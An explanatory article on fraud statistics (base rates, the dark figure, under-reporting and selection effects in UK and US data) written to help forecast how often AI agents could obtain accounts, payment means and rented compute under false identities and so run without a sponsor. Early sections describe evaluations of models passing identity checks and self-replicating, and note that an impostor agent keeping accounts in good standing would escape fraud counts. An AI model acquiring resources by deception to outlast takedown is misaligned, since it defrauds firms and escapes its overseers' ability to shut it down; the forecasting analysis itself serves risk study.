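# Undetected fraud and the use of fraud statistics to forecast AI agents' success

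## What a fraud base rate is and why forecasters use one

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a class of past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting point before looking at the details of a new case. Fraud base rates come from records of fraud, and banks, insurers and police forces are their usual users. People who study AI agents (software systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks on their own) now have a reason to use them too. An agent acting without a human sponsor would need accounts, a way to pay and rented computing power. Human fraudsters have long tried to get all of these under false pretences, so how often they succeed gives forecasters a starting point for estimating how often an agent would.

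In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe what a self-sovereign agent would have to manage. An ordinary agent runs on its sponsor's accounts, computing power and payment methods, and the sponsor can end it by revoking a credential. An agent that earned its own money would not need a sponsor, but it would still depend on a host or on an account tied to somebody's identity. Closing that account would stop the agent, however much money it held. Ordinary banking is also hard for agents because they have no identity as natural persons, so Qu and colleagues expect them to rely on cryptocurrency and on providers that accept it. An agent could also try to get access with a false identity, and fraud records are relevant to whether that would work.

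The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on some of the steps, including passing the identity checks that financial firms run on new customers and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 such tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks were simplified versions of the real actions, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often an agent would get past a real bank's checks. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that some current models can copy themselves from machine to machine in simplified tests, but a copy still needs a machine to run on, and somebody has to rent it one unless it uses hacked devices. Unlike these tests, fraud records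 describe what happened when people tried to deceive real firms.

Forecasters start from past cases largely because of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described the method's foundations in 1979. People who forecast from the details of their own case tend to be too optimistic. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) corrects for this with an "outside view", in which the forecaster places the new case in the distribution of outcomes for a set of similar past cases (the reference class), moves the first guess toward the average of that class, and widens the range of uncertainty to match.

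Choosing a reference class takes judgement. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) advises making the class broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) warns that a class of nearly identical cases may be too small to be informative. Suppose an agent wants a cloud account under an invented name. "All payment fraud" includes millions of cases, but most are purchases with stolen card details. "Invented customers at cloud providers" is a much closer match but includes far fewer cases. The outside view can also miss unprecedented outcomes, and an agent able to make thousands of attempts at once may produce one.

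Any success rate also needs a denominator, which here is the number of attempted frauds, whether they succeed or somebody blocks them. Bridges and railways are fairly easy to count because everyone can see them, whether or not they came in over budget. But fraudsters hide their successes, and their intended victims often delete failed attempts without thinking about them. Some cases are therefore more likely than others to enter the data, and the resulting distortion is called a selection effect.

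Existing models of AI misuse show where a base rate would go. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) breaks a cyberattack scenario into six steps, which begin with the number of attackers and the number of attempts they make in a year and end with the damage per successful attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) likewise keeps the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year and the probability of success apart. In its simplest form the calculation is a product:

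expected damage per year = N × a × p × D

Here N is the number of actors, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and D is the damage when it does. The forecaster wants to estimate p from fraud data. A figure such as "frauds per year" already includes the effects of N and a, so using it as p counts both twice.

### Four figures that share a name

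That mistake is easy to make because people use "the fraud rate" to mean at least four different things. British payment data contain at least a partial version of each.

Frauds per person is the most familiar. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, gives 4.06 million confirmed cases for 2025. Set against a population of about 69 million, that is roughly six cases per hundred people. Even this needs care, because UK Finance counts cards and accounts, so that one person with two defrauded cards makes two cases. (Ruth Ray, who signed the foreword, nonetheless writes of eight people defrauded every minute, which is about what one gets by dividing the cases by the minutes in a year.)

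Losses per unit of spending measure the burden of fraud on the payment system. For British cards the ratio was 0.057% in 2025, or 5.7p for every £100 spent, down from 0.084% in 2016. It falls when honest customers spend more, even if fraudsters are as successful as before. In 2025 it fell by 5% while the number of card fraud cases rose by 11%, so whether "the fraud rate" rose or fell depends on which figure is meant.

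Hardly anyone can calculate the share of fraudsters who are caught. The police unit that British banks fund has made 2,445 arrests and secured 1,110 convictions since 2004, but nobody knows how many offenders there were to catch. The ratio of convictions to arrests, about 45%, measures what happens after an arrest. It has little to do with whether the fraud worked, since a fraudster may succeed many times before being arrested.

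That leaves successes per attempt. An invented example shows why it is the one that matters. A bank has 100,000 customers who spend £500 million a year, and twenty fraudsters try to open accounts under false names. In the first year they make 1,000 attempts and get 100 accounts, each of which costs the bank £500. The bank then tightens its checks. In the second year the fraudsters make 4,000 attempts and again get 100 accounts, at the same cost. The police catch one fraudster each year.

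| Figure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds per customer | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Losses per pound spent | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Offenders caught per offender | 5% | 5% |
| Successes per attempt | 10% | 2.5% |

A newcomer's single attempt is a quarter as likely to succeed in the second year as in the first, and only the bottom line of the table shows this change. Someone who mistook frauds per customer for the chance of success would estimate it at one in a thousand, while reasoning from the 95% of offenders who go free would give far too high an estimate.

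Firms publish the share of fraud attempts that succeed less often than any other fraud figure. To publish it, a bank would have to count the fraud it blocked in the same way as the fraud it lost money to, and UK Finance leaves all failed attempts out of its confirmed cases. UK Finance does publish the value of fraud stopped and lost. In 2025 the industry stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud (payments the account holder did not approve) and lost £703 million, so about 30% of the attempted amount got through. By the same calculation, the share was about 31% for cards, 30% for remote banking and under 4% for cheques.

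The 30% figure is the share of attempted fraud that succeeded by value, but a forecaster needs the share of attempts that succeeded. That share is higher than 30% if banks stop large payments more reliably than small ones, and lower if they stop small ones more reliably. The mix of sizes also changes over time. The average loss per card fraud case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, as criminals moved toward many small frauds. The total for attempted fraud also includes only what somebody recognised as fraud.

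### The dark figure

Unrecognised frauds are part of the dark figure, the crimes missing from a given set of statistics. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet took up this problem in 1831, after Alphonse de Candolle had pointed out that the courts see only the known part of an unknown total. In *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (English translation 1984), Quetelet conceded that crime statistics would be useless unless we assume that the ratio of known offences to all offences is "pretty nearly invariable". If K is the number of known offences, T is the total and r is the ratio, then K = r × T. If r stays the same from year to year, a 10% rise in K means a 10% rise in T, even if T is unknown.

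Quetelet knew that r differs between crimes. He thought it was close to one for murder in a well-policed society, perhaps lower for poisoning, and possibly very low for theft and minor offences. He thought it depended on how active the justice system was, how carefully offenders hid, and whether victims knew they had been wronged and were willing to complain. He argued that r would hold steady if these causes did, and he found support in the regularity of the French courts, which tried between 7,000 and 7,300 people a year for serious crimes and convicted about 61% of them.

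This support is weaker than he thought. Courts with the same number of judges may try about the same number of people each year however many crimes are committed. Comparisons between groups also need r to be equal across the groups. Quetelet estimated that Frenchmen aged 21 to 25 were more prone to theft than those aged 35 to 40 by a ratio of five to three, assuming that the records were equally likely to omit either group. If the courts had been twice as likely to catch the younger thieves, the true ratio would have been five to six, making the older men more prone to theft. A perfectly stable r would show trends, but a forecaster who wants to know what share of attempts succeed needs the value of r.

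By the end of the nineteenth century, critics had identified what crime statistics left out, which the encyclopedia entry *Statistics* lists as "undetected, unreported, unacted upon, or unrecorded crime". *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) describes two camps in the later dispute over what this missing part consists of. "Realists" wanted statistics to cover as much as possible of the crime that takes place. "Institutionalists" replied that crime has a valid meaning only in terms of an organised, legitimate response to it. Biderman and Reiss concluded that when a new method reveals part of the dark figure, which cases it selects matters more than how many it reveals. The same applies to success rates. People remember losing money better than they remember ignoring an email, so a new source could turn up a million extra frauds, nearly all of them successes,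 and make the estimate worse.

Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963) argued in *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* that specific organisations compile the official figures, so one has to explain the rates by what those organisations do. Officials may know a person is guilty and still not process the case, and they relabel offences when evidence is thin or as part of a deal.

A forecaster can accept only part of this argument, because whether an agent holds a working account does not depend on what a bank calls the account. But the argument seems right as a warning about the published numbers. UK Finance, for example, generally counts a case only when somebody has lost money. An impostor who opens an account under a false name and pays every bill on time causes no such loss, so the case is not counted. An agent that needs steady service would have good reason to behave the same way.

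A fraud can be missing from a data set for three reasons. First, it may be unreported, meaning the victim knows of it but did not report it, as when a cardholder gets a refund from the bank and never calls the police. Second, it may be undetected, meaning no victim, firm or authority has noticed it. UK Finance counts investment and romance scams when somebody confirms them, sometimes years after the first payment, so its 2025 total includes some frauds that were undetected in earlier years. Third, a firm or the police may have recorded the fraud as something else. For example, a lender may write off a loan to a fictitious borrower as an ordinary bad debt.

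A fraud generally enters a police count only if someone discovers it, it is reported, and the police classify the report as fraud. The detection likelihood is the share of committed frauds that anyone ever discovers. Suppose it is 50%, victims report 30% of the frauds they discover, and the police classify 80% of those reports as fraud. The recording probability, meaning the chance that an attempt of a given kind ends up in the data set in use, is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 12%, for these successful frauds. Blocked attempts will have a different recording probability. Surveys of victims can recover some of the unreported frauds, and a search through the lender's bad debts can recover some of the mislabelled ones, but neither method recovers many frauds that nobody has noticed.

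Even a forecaster who knew the true rate of successes per attempt would still have to decide what counts as success. A fraudster usually wants a cash-out, which means turning fraudulent access into money once, after which the access may be lost. The average case of online or telephone purchase with stolen card details was worth £132 in 2025, and once the goods have arrived, the thief has little reason to care when the bank cancels the card. An agent that rents servers, by contrast, needs sustained access, which means working accounts, payment means or computing power over a long period. It also needs renewal, which means replacing each account or payment means that a provider closes or that runs out.

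Qu and colleagues express the condition as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, where each λ is a number of instances per unit of time. A line of copies persists only while new instances start up faster than others take them down. The success rate per attempt and the number of attempts affect λ_spawn, while λ_takedown depends on how long fraudulent access lasts. In AISI's 2025 tests, models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to keep hold of the machines. Counts of fraud cases don't measure duration. Under UK Finance's method, for example, a misused card is one case whether the misuse lasts an afternoon or a year.

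## How frauds are reported, recorded and charged

The earlier example used invented rates to get a recording probability of 12%. Real figures exist for some of the steps in England and Wales, because a large survey covers both reported and unreported frauds, and a single police force records fraud for both nations. Before anyone can be charged, the police must also pass the recorded fraud to an investigator and find a suspect, and most cases drop out well before a charge.

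Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales visit households and ask people aged 16 and over what crimes they have experienced in the past 12 months. The police count of frauds comes from Report Fraud, the City of London Police's national reporting service. It combines reports from the public with referrals from UK Finance and from Cifas, a fraud prevention service whose member organisations file details of actual and attempted frauds against them. The Office for National Statistics publishes figures from all these sources.

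| Source, year to June 2026 | Frauds | Whose frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Crime Survey | 4.5 million (estimate) | People in private households, whether or not they reported |
| Direct reports to Report Fraud | 348,944 | People and businesses that chose to report |
| Cifas referrals | 405,990 | Cifas member organisations |
| UK Finance information reports | About 1 million | Banks and other UK Finance members |

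### From the victim to the police

A fraud that nobody has noticed is missing from all four rows. The victim had no contact with the offender in 79% of the frauds in the survey for the year to March 2025, and in 90% of bank and credit account frauds. The only sign may then be an unfamiliar payment on a statement. While 72% of people told ONS interviewers that they regularly check their transactions, the rest could easily miss a small payment.

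People who notice a loss may not think of it as a crime. For the Home Office's *Understanding the cyber crime and fraud victim journey* (2025), the research company Ipsos interviewed 56 victims of fraud and cyber crime. Many couldn't say which offence had happened to them, so they were unsure whether they could report it and to whom. Those who had lost an amount that mattered to them were more likely to see themselves as victims of crime, and those who did were more likely to report.

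Victims reported fraud mainly to get their money back. They typically went to whoever seemed most likely to compensate them, such as the bank or the website where the fraud took place. Few knew of Action Fraud, as the national reporting service was called until December 2025, and some who did saw no benefit in contacting it. Others thought the crime too minor or doubted the police could do anything.

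The interviews are better evidence of why people drop out than of how many do, because 48 of the 56 victims had reported to somebody and nearly all had told the recruiters that the crime affected them a great deal or a fair amount. Cardholders who have their money back have little left to gain from going to the police. Among frauds in the survey that caused a loss, victims got a full refund in 70% overall and in 85% of bank and credit account frauds.

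Victims reported only one fraud in eight to the police or Action Fraud, according to survey estimates that ONS published with its bulletin for the year to March 2025. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* gives one in seven for the year to September 2024. These rates cover frauds against people in households and leave out reports made only to a bank.

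Direct reports in the table come to about 8% of the survey's total. Adding the industry referrals raises the share to 39%, nearly three times the survey's own reporting rate, but this share doesn't measure how often victims report fraud. Banks decide which frauds to refer, and the customer may never have thought of calling the police. Many of the frauds that Cifas members file had no household victim.

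The time periods don't match either. People interviewed between July 2025 and June 2026 described frauds that took place between July 2024 and May 2026, while the Report Fraud total covers a single year of reports.

The survey and Action Fraud figures still differ when the comparison is restricted to direct reports. Victims said in the survey that they reported one-eighth of frauds, which would be 525,000 of the 4.2 million in the year to March 2025. Action Fraud recorded only 299,046 that year, even though its total included frauds against businesses. Some of the missing reports probably went to local police forces. OSR notes that frauds reported to other bodies should also reach Action Fraud but don't always. Victims may also have described several frauds in one report, or made reports that never became crime records. Dividing Action Fraud's total by the survey's gives 7%, and anyone who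 took that for the reporting rate would conclude that victims report fraud about half as often as they said they did.

### What the police record

Under the old system, a victim who used Action Fraud's website had to choose the offence from a list. The official counting rules contain 62 categories of fraud, and OSR found that a quarter of the offences recorded in the 13 months to March 2025 were classed as "other fraud". The rules had no category for courier fraud, in which a caller poses as a police officer or a bank official. A 2022 study by Correia found that courier fraud made up 36% of the "other" cases that could be given a type. Some reports lacked the detail the force needed to create a crime record or classify the crime correctly.

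Nobody outside the force has measured how often this happens. The police inspectorate audits how accurately other crimes are recorded but has never audited fraud recording, and it has no plans to start, according to ONS's *Improving the quality of fraud and computer misuse statistics* (2025). No published figure can replace the earlier example's assumption that the police classify 80% of reports as fraud.

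Cifas members, whose industry referrals also count towards the total, investigate a case before filing it and need clear, relevant and rigorous evidence. They don't file a case if the circumstances didn't warrant closing the account. These rules should keep out false accusations. They also exclude frauds that a firm suspects but cannot prove, and frauds that a lender has written off as bad debt.

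UK Finance runs two separate collections of fraud data. The 4.06 million loss-making cases in its annual report come from members' monthly returns. The roughly 1 million reports in the police series are intelligence that members choose to share because it might help an investigation. The two totals cover slightly different areas and periods, but most of the gap is due to the collections' different purposes. The smaller figure is also partly an estimate, because UK Finance's data cover the whole United Kingdom and the Home Office scales them down using the proportion of Cifas cases that belong to England and Wales. As of OSR's review, the Home Office had not asked Cifas for an updated proportion since 2021.

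A single fraud can also be recorded more than once. Some firms belong to both Cifas and UK Finance and may report the same case to both, while the customer reports it directly. The old system did not remove these duplicates, and nobody knows how many there are. The recorded total can therefore exceed the number of frauds detected and still be far below the number committed.

Two industry bodies, UK Finance and Cifas, supply about three-quarters of all recorded fraud. All of the UK Finance reports and most of the Cifas ones concern cheques, cards and online bank accounts, a type that makes up only about 8% of what people report to Action Fraud themselves. A forecaster who uses recorded fraud as a reference class is therefore mostly looking at fraud involving cards and bank accounts.

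### Investigation and charge

The latest charge figures are for the year to March 2025. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) left out the fraud chapter because the City of London Police had suspended its data supply while it moved to the new system. The previous edition, *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025), gives 1,225,778 recorded frauds. Analysts at the City of London Police screened them and referred 50,715 (about 4%) to local forces. Forces closed 42,847 fraud cases during the year, and 5,530 of these ended in a charge or a court summons.

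Most recorded frauds are never referred to police forces, because analysts refer only cases with a viable lead. Many offenders work from abroad and leave no evidence comparable to CCTV footage. Of the cases that forces closed, 29% had no identified suspect. In another 30%, the police had a suspect and a willing victim but not enough evidence. In 18%, the victim did not support further action.

The apparent charge rate depends heavily on what one divides by.

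| 5,530 charges or summonses as a share of | Share |
|---|---|
| Frauds estimated by the Crime Survey (4.2 million) | 0.13% |
| All recorded frauds (1,225,778) | 0.45% |
| Frauds recorded by Action Fraud alone (299,046) | 1.8% |
| Frauds referred to local forces (50,715) | 11% |
| Fraud cases closed (42,847) | 13% |

None of these figures is the chance that a given fraud leads to a charge. The Home Office cannot link a fraud's outcome to the original record, so the charges counted in one year include some for frauds from earlier years. In the year to March 2024, forces received 24,870 referrals and closed 41,612 cases, which is 167% of the number received.

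These ratios can be misleading. The following year, charges rose by 49% but referrals doubled, so charges per referral fell from 15% to 11% even though the police had not become worse at charging people. Most of the new referrals went to the Metropolitan Police in London, whose total rose from 4,834 to 27,832, and the Home Office mentions one very large case among them. The Metropolitan Police also had trouble submitting its outcomes that year.

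The figure of 5,530 counts offences, and investigators can link hundreds of offences to one suspect or group, so the number of people charged could be much smaller. Other agencies sometimes lead fraud investigations and don't have to submit their results. Charges, like arrests, provide little evidence of whether a fraud worked, and the 99.87% of frauds in the survey with no matching charge did not all succeed.

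### When the recording changes

In the year to June 2026, direct reports rose by 15%, Cifas referrals by 8% and UK Finance reports by 79%. Together, they rose by about 40%. More than four-fifths of the increase came from UK Finance, whose rise ONS attributes mainly to greater engagement with its members. Because banks were passing on more of what they knew, the 40% increase does not show how much fraud itself rose.

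The number of reports from UK Finance had also risen substantially between 2022 and 2024, when it was pushing members to share more intelligence. OSR thought a real increase in fraud was unlikely to explain that rise.

The launch of Report Fraud on 4 December 2025 changed the count in several ways. Until then, only frauds reported directly to Action Fraud counted as crimes. Referrals from the industry bodies Cifas and UK Finance counted as information reports, and both bodies passed on only some of the cases that might have been crimes. Cifas now shares all such cases, and the police record them as crimes if they meet the counting rules. UK Finance's reports are still information only. The police also plan to search for duplicates, beginning with Cifas, which could lower the total. ONS left recorded fraud out of its July 2026 bulletin while the City of London Police was changing systems.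 When the figures returned in October, ONS warned that some of the rise in direct reports and Cifas referrals was due to improvements in the system.

Quetelet's stable ratio of known to total offences didn't hold here. If the true number of frauds against UK Finance's members had not changed, a 79% rise in reports would mean that the probability of a fraud being recorded had risen by 79%. Anyone who assumed that probability was constant would have wrongly concluded that fraud itself had risen by 79%.

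The Crime Survey avoids this problem because its interviewers ask people the same questions however the police handle reports. It found an 11% rise over the same year, to 4.5 million. But the survey has trouble detecting small changes because it relies on a sample. The estimate three months earlier was also 4.5 million, up from 4.2 million a year before, but ONS did not find that rise statistically significant.

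### Multiplying reported losses

American agencies and campaigners often try to correct for under-reporting with a multiplier. They divide the losses victims reported by the share of fraud they think victims report. If people report a tenth of the money lost, the true total is ten times the reported one. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed reporting rate.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collected reports of $12.5 billion in fraud losses for 2024. It estimates that the true figure could be as much as $195.9 billion. The estimate draws on survey research by FTC economist Keith Anderson, who found in 2021 that 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau (a private body that handles consumer complaints). Dividing $12.5 billion by 4.8% would give $260 billion. The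 FTC's estimate is lower because it accounts for victims complaining more often when they lose more. At $195.9 billion, victims would have reported 6.4% of the money they lost.

The FTC estimates that adults aged 60 and over lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in the same year. The upper figure is eight times the lower because the FTC assumes for the upper figure that victims leave most large losses unreported, and for the lower that they report far more of them.

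Large losses have this much influence because they make up most of the money. Suppose an agency receives reports of $100 million in small losses and $900 million in large ones. If victims report 5% of each, the true total is $20 billion. If they report 5% of the small losses but half of the large ones, the true total is $3.8 billion, made up of $2 billion in small losses and $1.8 billion in large ones. Few people in any survey have lost a very large sum, so there is little evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth.

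The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, uses a single multiplier of 7.1, which is one divided by a reporting rate of 14%. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) found that 14% of fraud victims had gone to the police, in a survey covering 2017. That is a share of victims, though, and the multiplier applies it to money. The two shares are equal only if the size of a loss has no bearing on whether the victim reports it. In general, with x for the loss in an incident and r for the chance that the victim reports it,

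share of money reported = average r + Cov(x, r) / average x

The covariance, Cov(x, r), is positive when victims report larger losses more often. The share of money reported is then higher than the share of incidents reported, so the right multiplier is smaller than 7.1.

The Crime Survey's loss figures suggest how much this could matter. Among frauds that caused a loss in the year to March 2025, 70% cost the victim less than £250, and 1% cost £10,000 or more. The table below combines this distribution with invented average losses and reporting rates. The rates are set so that victims report 14% of incidents overall.

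| Loss | Incidents | Average loss | Share reported | Money lost | Money reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £250 | 70 | £80 | 8% | £5,600 | £448 |
| £250 to £999 | 19 | £500 | 20% | £9,500 | £1,900 |
| £1,000 to £9,999 | 10 | £2,500 | 40% | £25,000 | £10,000 |
| £10,000 or more | 1 | £25,000 | 60% | £25,000 | £15,000 |
| All | 100 | £651 | 14% | £65,100 | £27,348 |

Victims in this example report 14% of the incidents but 42% of the money lost, so the total loss is 2.4 times the reported loss. Multiplying the reported loss by 7.1, the ratio for incidents, would give an estimate of about £194,000, three times the true loss.

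Anderson's research and the Home Office interviews both suggest that people report larger losses more often, although the interviews can't be used to measure how much more often. Shame could make some people less likely to report large losses. Victims of cryptocurrency scams in particular told the interviewers that they felt guilty about having taken a risk to make quick money, and if the people who lose most in such scams stay silent, 7.1 could even be too low. I don't expect this to outweigh the general pattern, but no public data settle the question.

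The BJS survey allows a rough check of the Consumer Federation's multiplier. It put total losses for 2017 at $3.2 billion, about 3.5 times the $905 million of fraud losses that people reported to the FTC that year. That ratio is half the Consumer Federation's multiplier, but BJS used a narrower definition of fraud than the FTC, and the two did not cover the same cases. Another weakness of the 14% is that it measures reporting to the police. Victims may report to the FTC or the FBI's online crime centre at quite different rates, and a multiplier works only if its reporting rate and its reported losses are for the same agency.

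Even a perfect multiplier would bring a forecaster no closer to the number of attempts, because blocked ones involve no loss.

### Errors in the surveys

Every multiplier is based on a survey of victims, as is the one-in-eight reporting rate, so errors in the surveys affect both. The Crime Survey's largest gap is fraud against businesses, which OSR calls the key gap in the official fraud statistics. A separate Home Office survey in 2024 found that 27% of businesses with employees had experienced fraud in the previous 12 months, most commonly fake invoices (11%). An AI agent that rented servers under an invented name would be deceiving a company, so a survey of households would miss it. The Crime Survey's 4.5 million frauds therefore include few cases of the kind that matters most for such an agent.

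The survey also leaves out people in care homes and student halls, and ONS estimates that 48% of the adults it approached took part in the year to March 2026. ONS weights the answers so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as age. This weighting would not remove the bias if recent fraud victims were less willing than similar people to let an interviewer in, or more eager to talk.

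Respondents leave out frauds they haven't noticed, but they can also inflate the survey's total by describing an honest dispute with a shop as fraud. The survey found that 7.8% of people had been victims in the year to March 2026. If one in a hundred people who had suffered no fraud mistakenly said they had, about 12% of those apparent victims would not have been defrauded. The same error would distort estimates of rare frauds far more. For a type that affects one person in 200, the apparent number of victims would be about three times the real number.

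Survey estimates of money lost to cybercrime can also depend heavily on a few respondents, a problem Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research described in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). The title refers to surveys in which men report more female partners on average than women report male ones. The two averages should be equal in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, and a few men who give very large numbers can account for much of the gap. Losses to cybercrime are just as uneven. If 1,000 people are surveyed to represent a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

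Errors of this kind don't cancel out as they can in an election poll, where mistakes in favour of one candidate can offset mistakes in favour of the other. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so no answer can offset a wildly exaggerated one. A larger sample helps less than one might expect, because most respondents lost nothing and the total depends on the few who lost a great deal. If a survey misses those few altogether, its estimate will be too low.

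The Crime Survey is much larger than the surveys Florêncio and Herley criticised, but its estimates of the money lost have the same weakness. Its 31,350 respondents represent about 49 million people, or roughly 1,560 each. About 3 million frauds in the year to March 2025 caused a loss, and 1% of them cost £10,000 or more, so the survey's evidence on losses of that size comes from roughly twenty answers. In the invented example above, such losses made up 38% of the money. Single answers affect the count of frauds much less. One respondent who claimed to have lost £500,000 in one fraud would add about £780 million to the estimated losses, but only about 1,560 frauds to a total of 4.5 million.

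## How uneven recording changes the apparent success rate

The gaps described so far mostly concern frauds that worked, but a success rate also depends on the failures. A source that records a larger or smaller share of failures than of successes gives the wrong rate, even if every case in it is accurate.

Suppose fraudsters make N attempts and a share p of them succeed. A data set includes each success with probability r_S and each failure with probability r_F. On average it will hold N × p × r_S successes and N × (1 − p) × r_F failures. Dividing the successes by the failures cancels N and leaves

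apparent odds of success = p / (1 − p) × r_S / r_F

If the true success rate is p, the true odds are p / (1 − p), the number of successes for each failure. The apparent odds are the true odds multiplied by the probability that a success is recorded and divided by the probability that a failure is recorded. The apparent success rate is therefore right on average if a source records one in a hundred successes and one in a hundred failures, but too low if it records every failure and only half the successes.

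Suppose 300 of 1,000 attempts to open an account with false details succeed. The provider logs 90% of the attempts it blocks and later discovers 20% of the successes. Victims complain about 20% of the successes and 2% of the failures.

| | All attempts | Provider's logs | Victims' complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Failures | 700 | 630 | 14 |
| Ratio r_S / r_F | | 0.22 | 10 |
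| Odds of success | 0.43 | 0.095 | 4.3 |
| Success rate | 30% | 8.7% | 81% |

Both sources hold 60 successes, so the gap between 8.7% and 81% comes entirely from the number of failures they hold.

If the ratio stayed constant, a forecaster could still follow changes over time, much as Quetelet hoped to do with a constant share of known crimes, but only by using the odds of success instead of the rate. If the true success rate halved from 30% to 15%, the rate in the complaints would fall only from 81% to 64%. The odds in the complaints would fall from 4.3 to 1.8, by the same factor as the true odds.

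### Which way each source leans

A provider sees most of the attempts it blocks, because its own systems do the blocking, but it learns of a success only if something later reveals the fraud. Its logs should therefore have a ratio below one and make fraud look harder than it is.

The example's 20% discovery rate is invented, but research on social media accounts gives some idea of real values. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) checked 11,457 accounts advertised for sale on public marketplaces and found that 19.7% were inactive. The share ranged from 5% on YouTube to 48% on TikTok. The example's apparent success rate would be 2.3% with a discovery rate of 5%, and 19% with a discovery rate of 48%.

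These accounts match the example only loosely, because some owners had deleted or renamed them and some may have opened them honestly before deciding to sell. The sample also leaves out accounts that a platform closed before anyone could advertise them, so platforms may catch more accounts than these figures suggest.

Fraud can also be discovered long after it happens. In 2013, *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* followed 27 merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts. The researchers used what they learned to search existing accounts, found several million fraudulent ones, and got Twitter to disable 95% of them. Krebs on Security (2013) reported that only 5% of the accounts bought from web storefronts had eventually been discovered to be fraudulent.

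A search like this makes fraudsters look more successful. If the provider in the example searched its accounts and raised the share of successful frauds it discovered from 20% to 80%, the apparent success rate would rise from 8.7% to 28%, even though the true rate had not changed. Better logging of blocked attempts has the opposite effect. If the provider logged all of them instead of 90%, the apparent rate would fall to 7.9%, further from the true rate.

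Customers help banks find successful frauds. In the Crime Survey for the year to March 2019, ONS found that 40% of fraud victims had spotted the missing money or an unfamiliar transaction themselves, while 31% had heard from their bank or card company. An account in the name of an invented person has no genuine customer to check the statements, so fraud on such accounts may be discovered less often than fraud on stolen cards.

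The formula also ignores honest people, who can be logged as frauds by mistake. If the provider's checks wrongly rejected 1% of 100,000 honest applicants, the log would include those 1,000 people as blocked frauds, and the apparent success rate would fall from 8.7% to 3.6%.

Complaints, by contrast, should overstate scammers' success rate, since people who have lost nothing have little reason to complain. Of the 2.6 million people who reported fraud to the FTC in 2024, 38% said they had lost money. Nobody knows how many scam approaches Americans received that year, but if one in a thousand had succeeded, the 38% figure would mean that successful scams were about 600 times as likely to be reported as failed ones.

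The FTC's figure had been 27% in 2023, when the number of reports was about the same. The apparent odds of success therefore rose by two-thirds in a year. About 15% fewer people reported a fraud that had cost them nothing. Scams may have become more effective, or people may have grown tired of reporting scam messages. The complaints alone aren't enough to distinguish a change in p from a change in the ratio.

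Some sources leave out failures by design. In 2021 the Bureau of Justice Statistics stopped asking about attempted incidents in its US identity theft survey, partly to spare respondents effort. That makes r_F zero and the apparent success rate 100%, whatever the true rate. r_S also depends heavily on who collects the complaints. In the same survey, 67% of identity theft victims told a bank or card company and 7% told the police.

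Complaints also require a victim who can complain. About 0.6% of US residents in the survey said someone had used their information to open a new account. When a fraudster invents a person instead of impersonating one, only the provider can complain, and it may not have noticed the fraud. For such frauds, r_S could be close to zero, and complaints might make success look rarer than it is.

The direction of bias in press reports is harder to establish, because journalists don't publish a count of the cases they leave out. A large theft makes a better story than a rejected application, which suggests a ratio above one, although the press can cover only successes that somebody has discovered. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio complained in 2009 that popular accounts of online crime tended to be sensational. They also noted that the research firm Gartner had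 put American phishing losses for 2007 at $3.2 billion, some fifty times their own estimate of about $60 million. Inflated loss estimates are only indirect evidence about success rates, but a preference for spectacular cases would inflate both the estimates and the apparent success rate.

For prosecutions, whether the ratio is above or below one depends on what counts as success. If success means getting the money, the ratio is probably above one, since police and prosecutors have more reason to pursue a fraud that did serious harm. ONS notes that police data mostly cover the more serious frauds. If success means keeping an account open under a false name, the ratio is probably far below one, because an investigation that identifies the offender will usually end the access. Prosecutors can also charge someone whose fraud failed, because in English law a person commits fraud by dishonestly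 making a false statement for gain, even if nobody believes it.

Among other crimes, too, serious offences are more likely to lead to a conviction. Farrington, Bergstrøm and Jolliffe (2023), in *Childhood predictors of successful self-reported delinquents*, compared what London boys admitted to interviewers with their criminal records. For offences committed between the ages of 10 and 18, the boys admitted about 9 burglaries or vehicle thefts per conviction, and about 55 lesser offences, such as shoplifting and vandalism, per conviction. A burglary or vehicle theft was therefore about six times as likely to lead to a conviction as a lesser offence.

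### Which offenders get caught

Court records also cover only convicted offenders, who may be less skilled than other offenders, more active, or easier for the police to reach. The London study has some evidence for each possibility. It followed 411 boys from the age of eight or nine, and 246 of them admitted at least one of five property offences between the ages of 10 and 18. By the age of 26, 120 of those 246 had a conviction of some kind and 126 had none.

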